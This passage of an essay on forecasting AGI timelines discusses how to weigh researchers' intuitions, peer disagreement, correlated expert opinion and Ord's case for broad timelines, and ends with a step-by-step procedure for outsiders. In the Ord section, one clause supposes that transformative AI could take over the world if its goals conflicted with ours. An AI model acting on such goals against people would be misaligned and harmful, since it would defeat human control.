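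In both cases you recognise 90% of the lasting obstacles, and you might feel equally sure. The difference comes entirely from your false alarms. People easily forget these because they lose interest in an obstacle once it has been overcome.

A habitual pessimist's intuition is more informative when it is optimistic. The person with 60 false alarms feels "it will fall" about 10 obstacles that stand and 40 that fall, so when they have this feeling, the chance that the obstacle will stand drops from 50% to 20%. That 30-point change is three times as large as the change when they feel pessimistic.

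Few researchers know their own rates, though. Suppose a researcher remembers judging four obstacles that later fell, one of which they had wrongly expected to last. Someone with a false-alarm rate of 15% would have a 37% chance of exactly that record, and someone with a rate of 60% would have a 15% chance. The record therefore favours the better rate by only about 2.4 to 1, even if the researcher has remembered all four honestly. Researchers would learn more about their rates from written predictions than from remembering their past judgments better.

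### Can people just keep the intuitions they like?

All of these tests are easy to abuse. A sceptic can blame optimists' beliefs on their salaries and overlook their own failure of imagination, while an optimist does the reverse, and both will think they have been careful. Sempere, for example, distrusts the arguments he has heard for AI risk because, he says, a small, clever community has spent years finding them, and nobody has spent as long looking for arguments against it. That is a fair reason not to accept the first argument he can't answer. But the same reasoning could protect almost any belief from counterarguments, and Sempere himself wondered whether he had left himself unable to learn from other people's arguments about AI.

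Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents suggest a remedy, telling him that a general counterargument is "a blade you should try turning against yourself". Some of the people in this section have arguments that also count against their own views. If Soares discounts "AI can't even do this" because it has failed so often, he should also discount "the rest may fall quickly", which Simon and Minsky wrongly believed in the 1960s. Karpathy has seen many people predict too much progress, but forecasters have also predicted too little, as they did for the olympiad.

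One check is to ask whether you would still trust an intuition with the same history of feedback if it pointed the other way. Another is to note whether each intuition you reject would have made your date for AGI earlier or later. If you reject five and all of them would have made it later, you should be suspicious. If each were equally likely to point either way, all five would point the same way only one time in 16. There may be a good reason they do, such as a shared mistake behind them, but you should be able to say what it is.

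The objection is right about dates for AGI, because there is no record to check whether researchers are just trusting the intuitions they like. They have to distrust all their intuitions about those dates, including the ones they like, and accept a wide range. The objection is much weaker for nearer questions, because researchers can check a written record to see which intuitions failed, including ones they would prefer to keep.

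Cotra's report shows how hard it is, even for an honest forecaster, to know which of your own intuitions to trust. She correctly identified the part of her model she knew least about, but then used another intuition to adjust it towards slower progress, and her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. She knew the estimate was weak, but not which way it was wrong, so she needed a wider range on both sides.

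## How should an outsider combine conflicting expert views?

Someone who has never trained a neural network has few intuitions of their own, so they have to rely on those of LeCun, Sutskever, Karpathy and others, which conflict. Averaging everyone's predicted dates for advanced AI discards much of what the experts know.

### What two equals should do

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right half the time. Christensen thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

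Adam Elga defends the same policy, the equal weight view, by asking what would happen if people favoured their own judgment. In his example, two equally good judges watch a long series of horse races without learning the official results. Whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude that she is the better judge with no evidence except her own opinions.

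Researchers sometimes say that they and their opponents weigh the evidence differently. Christensen tests this excuse with two doctors who have examined the same patient. One is 65% confident in the simpler diagnosis, which calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 65% confident in the diagnosis that fits the data slightly better. The first doctor can hardly tell the second, "Your view is just as reasonable as mine, but I'm ordering the painful treatment." Either the second doctor has made a mistake or the first should be less sure. Likewise, someone staking a billion dollars on scaling should either conclude that LeCun's doubts are mistaken or be less confident in scaling.

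Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* rejects the equal weight view. Kelly agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, their owners should trust them equally. But the owners have only the readings to go on, whereas two jurors who disagree also have the evidence they heard in court. On Kelly's total evidence view, what the jurors should believe depends on both that evidence and the fact that they disagree. A juror who has assessed strong evidence correctly may not have to move halfway towards the view of one who has misjudged it.

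But the juror who misread the evidence also feels sure. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the problem as unsolved, because a person who changes their view seems to ignore the original evidence, while a person who keeps it seems to ignore the disagreement. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* takes Kelly's challenge seriously but still favors giving both sides close to equal weight.

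These philosophers mostly ask what the two disputants should do. An outsider can borrow Elga's test and ask how likely each expert seemed to be right before hearing their answers, leaving aside the disputed arguments. Experts who seemed equally likely to be right get equal weight. Kelly's view matters when the outsider can check some of the evidence. For example, GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a different harness than the earlier model's score. An outsider who knows this doesn't have to give equal weight to a commentator who compares the two scores directly.

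Elga's test also helps explain why experts rarely converge. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither regards the other as a peer. LeCun and Amodei also disagree about several related questions, including planning, scaling and how soon the remaining problems will be solved, so each can discount the other's view without inconsistency. Outsiders who haven't spent years reading only one side have less reason to discount either view.

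### Why Aumann's theorem doesn't settle it

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people cannot agree to disagree about the probability of an event, even if they have never shown each other their evidence, as long as three conditions hold. They must start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. They must update perfectly by Bayes's rule. Their current probabilities for the event must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

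AI researchers meet none of these conditions. They started with different ideas about how hard intelligence is, which is partly why they chose different employers. They often can't state the reasoning behind an intuition, let alone update it exactly. Their estimates are often about different events because they define AGI differently, and some researchers refuse to give a number. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone in this dispute is irrational, but it doesn't justify their ignoring each other either.

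Agreement of the kind Aumann described can also be worthless. Suppose two people each look at a different one of two fair coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50%, whatever they see. They could keep repeating their estimates without learning anything, though either could settle the question by telling the other what their coin shows. Similarly, researchers who share only their predicted dates can agree without having pooled what they know.

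### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with each of them.

A layperson usually can't check an argument's technical premises, but they can notice whether one side keeps answering objections while the other doesn't. For instance, they can follow the dispute over whether LeCun's argument about compounding errors still holds when models can correct their own mistakes. Goldman warns that a quick, polished answer may show only skill at debating.

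Credentials don't help much in choosing between conflicting expert views. LeCun's and Sutskever's show that both know how to build neural networks, but not which of them is better at judging what AGI needs.

Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, however, people on both sides have companies to finance. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests are more useful, such as ARC Prize's admission that it had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient than AI at its games.

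Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check. Only an astronomer can say now whether people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Similarly, anyone can check whether an AI won an olympiad gold medal.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, uses track records this way. He is sceptical that superintelligence will soon transform the world, but thinks the record on capabilities favours the people who expect it to. Superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to win olympiad gold by 2025. In contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in 2021 about the next five years that has held up surprisingly well.

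Kokotajlo's success deserves some weight, but outsiders heard about it partly because it was a success. If 50 people each wrote a scenario with a 5% chance of looking impressive five years later, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the scenarios did. His record, like everyone else's, also doesn't cover AGI itself.

Some philosophers object that a layperson needs expertise even to apply Goldman's tests. A layperson can easily check who predicted the gold medal, but judging how much it implies about continual learning is much harder. The tests therefore work best for narrow claims, and a layperson should be reluctant to use them to pick one expert to believe about everything.

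### Three specialists and one average

Suppose AGI requires overcoming three obstacles, say continual learning, world models and reliability, and there is one specialist in each. Each specialist gives a median estimate of 12 years for solving their own obstacle and 3 years for each of the others, because the problems other people work on look easier.

Assume that the waiting times are exponential, which means that an obstacle that is still standing is equally likely to fall in any coming year. If the median is *m* years, the chance that the obstacle falls within *t* years is

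1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

Over ten years, this gives a 0.439 probability of overcoming a 12-year obstacle and 0.901 for a 3-year obstacle. If all three obstacles must be overcome and they are independent, each specialist multiplies 0.439 × 0.901 × 0.901 and gets 36%. The average of the three forecasts is also 36%, which looks like a consensus. But asking the specialists which obstacle is hardest would show that they disagree about all three.

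The table shows how much the answer depends on who is right and how the obstacles are related.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must fall independently, and each specialist is right about their own | 0.439³ | 8% | 27 years |
| All three must fall independently, and the non-specialists are right | 0.901³ | 73% | 7 years |
| Average of the three overall forecasts | 0.439 × 0.901² | 36% | 14 years |
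| The three 12-year obstacles fall together | 0.439 | 44% | 12 years |
| Solving any one 12-year obstacle is enough | 1 − 0.561³ | 82% | 4 years |

In the last row, 0.561 is the chance that a 12-year obstacle is still standing after ten years.

Karpathy's view is closest to the first row, since he listed several abilities that agents lacked and expected each to take work. Benson-Tilsen would be more pessimistic because he thinks many of the missing insights have to come in order. If work on each obstacle could begin only after the previous one was solved, the chance would be 2%. The second row fits the commenter on *AGI in sight* who thought specialists would be right about the bottlenecks but wrong about the speed.

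The average, 36%, is correct if one obstacle is hard and the other two are easy. LeCun believes roughly this, with world models as the hard obstacle, and Patel believed roughly the same of continual learning. They can't both be right about which obstacle is hard, but their forecasts could still match.

Sutskever's view fits the fourth row. He traces many of the models' weaknesses to one failure to generalise, so a single discovery might fix them all. The last row suits people who expect the first big advance to lead to the rest. Greenblatt comes closest to this view, since he thought human-like learning efficiency could quickly lead to vastly superhuman AI. But he made that argument only about learning, and it is harder to believe that solving reliability alone would have the same effect.

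If you average the forecasts for each obstacle before multiplying, each has a 75% chance of being solved within ten years, and the chance that all three are solved is 42%. The result therefore depends on which forecasts you average. These numbers are invented, and real obstacles are unlikely to have a constant chance of being solved. But the forecast moved from 8% to 44% only because of a different belief about whether the obstacles have a common solution, which ordinary surveys of dates don't measure. Each specialist's estimate of their own obstacle stayed the same.

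An outsider also cannot assume that specialists are right about the obstacles they study, since some may have chosen their subject because they already thought it was the hardest.

### When agreement adds little

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an obstacle will last ten years, and a researcher tells you it will. If she says this about 70% of the obstacles that last that long and 30% of those that don't, your estimate should rise to 70%. If a second, equally reliable researcher independently reaches the same view, it should rise to 84%.

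Now suppose that the second researcher is her colleague and agrees with her 90% of the time, whether or not she is right. You learn nothing from his agreement, so your estimate should stay at 70%. Goldman made this point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A colleague's agreement is evidence only to the extent that he would be less likely to agree if she were wrong. If he agrees 90% of the time when she is right but only 60% of the time when she is wrong, your estimate should rise to 78%.

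Researchers don't have to copy each other for their errors to be related. They may have read the same papers, used the same models or joined a company because they already shared its outlook. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their forecasts is then only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

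independent forecasts. If *ρ* is 0.5, a hundred colleagues are worth about two independent judges, and hiring another thousand wouldn't bring them above two. Nobody has measured *ρ* for AI researchers, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. But it shows why three people who disagree about most things and happen to agree about one obstacle can be better evidence than a whole laboratory.

Forecasts can be harder to combine when forecasters adjust to each other before publishing. Suppose one forecaster privately thinks AGI is 4 years away and four others think it is 10 years away. The first publishes 4. Each of the others in turn publishes the midpoint between their own impression and the average of the figures already published, which gives 7, 7.75, 8.1 and 8.4. The five published forecasts average about 7 years, although the independent impressions average 8.8, and readers can't tell that four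 of the five forecasters privately thought 10.

This is why forecasters should publish their independent impressions, even if they act on their all-things-considered beliefs. They can publish both numbers if they label which is which. An impression is still only partly independent, because most of what anyone knows about AI comes from other people.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, who proposed the constant-risk model of AI agents' failures, argued in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines for transformative AI, spreading their probability over many years, rather than short or long ones. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours.

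Ord's first reason for keeping a wide range is that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow one must think nearly all the others are badly wrong. His second is that individual experts' ranges are wide too. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon. In his forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away.

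A broad range of forecasts for transformative AI doesn't justify picking the year one likes best. Ord compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He wants people to prepare for an early arrival without giving up on slow projects. For example, a book might take five years to have any effect, and he gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then. Even if its arrival would make the book useless, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

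Ord and one forecaster who replied to him could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. The forecaster accepted the wide range but thought most people should still concentrate on the next few years, because an early arrival would be more dangerous and it's easier to plan for a world like the present one.

A more serious objection is that people who give a broad range can overlook relevant evidence. Someone who says "nobody knows" both before and after a test has ignored its result. Suppose you give equal credence to an account in which AGI comes soon and one in which it comes late. Under the first, there is a 60% chance that an AI will pass Patel's six-month video-editing test by the end of 2027. Under the second, the chance is 15%. If an AI passes by then, your credence in the first account should rise from 50% to 80%. If none does, it should fall to 32%.

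A range of dates also doesn't show which obstacle an expert considers hardest. In November, Williams reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others had independently verified the proof. This should matter a good deal to someone who thinks original ideas are the hardest part of AGI, depending on what Claude contributed, and much less to someone whose main doubt is continual learning. If both had given only a range from 2028 to 2060, nobody could tell which of them should revise it.

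Ord is right that the disagreement justifies a wide range of dates. But an outsider should base that range on separate judgements about what is missing and how the obstacles are related. Otherwise they won't know how to update it.

### A procedure for an outsider

1. **Write down one target and one deadline.** For example, ask whether AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2036. Leave out forecasts about something else, or adjust them and note that you did.

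2. **Take each obstacle separately.** For each expert, record whether they think present systems lack the ability, whether AGI needs it, and how long it will take to develop. Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values. New data may settle a difference about facts, but they won't settle one about values.

3. **Weight people by question.** Give a specialist more weight on what current models fail to do than on when AGI will arrive. For dates, look for written forecasts that have come due, including the ones that failed.

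4. **Group the opinions that share a source.** Ten people from one laboratory might count as two, and someone who says they are deferring to a colleague adds nothing to that colleague's view. Use independent impressions where you can find them.

5. **Decide how the obstacles combine.** Using the rows of the table above, you might give 20% to the specialists being right, 30% to the non-specialists, 20% to there being one hard obstacle, 20% to all three falling together and 10% to any one being enough. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 48%. Nearly half of this comes from the possibility that the non-specialists are right, so that is the assumption to investigate first. If you later ruled it out, the figure would fall to 37%.

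6. **Choose in advance what would make you reconsider.** Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Agents arguably reached the first early in 2026, with the web browser and the C compiler. The second seems further off, judging by Anthropic's own ratings of Claude's work. Add a trigger for each obstacle you think is hard, with a date by which you expect it to happen or not.

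7. **Test your plans against the whole range.** Check what each plan would cost you if AGI came in three years and if it came in thirty. If a plan is good only near your median date, change it or keep the commitment small enough to reverse.
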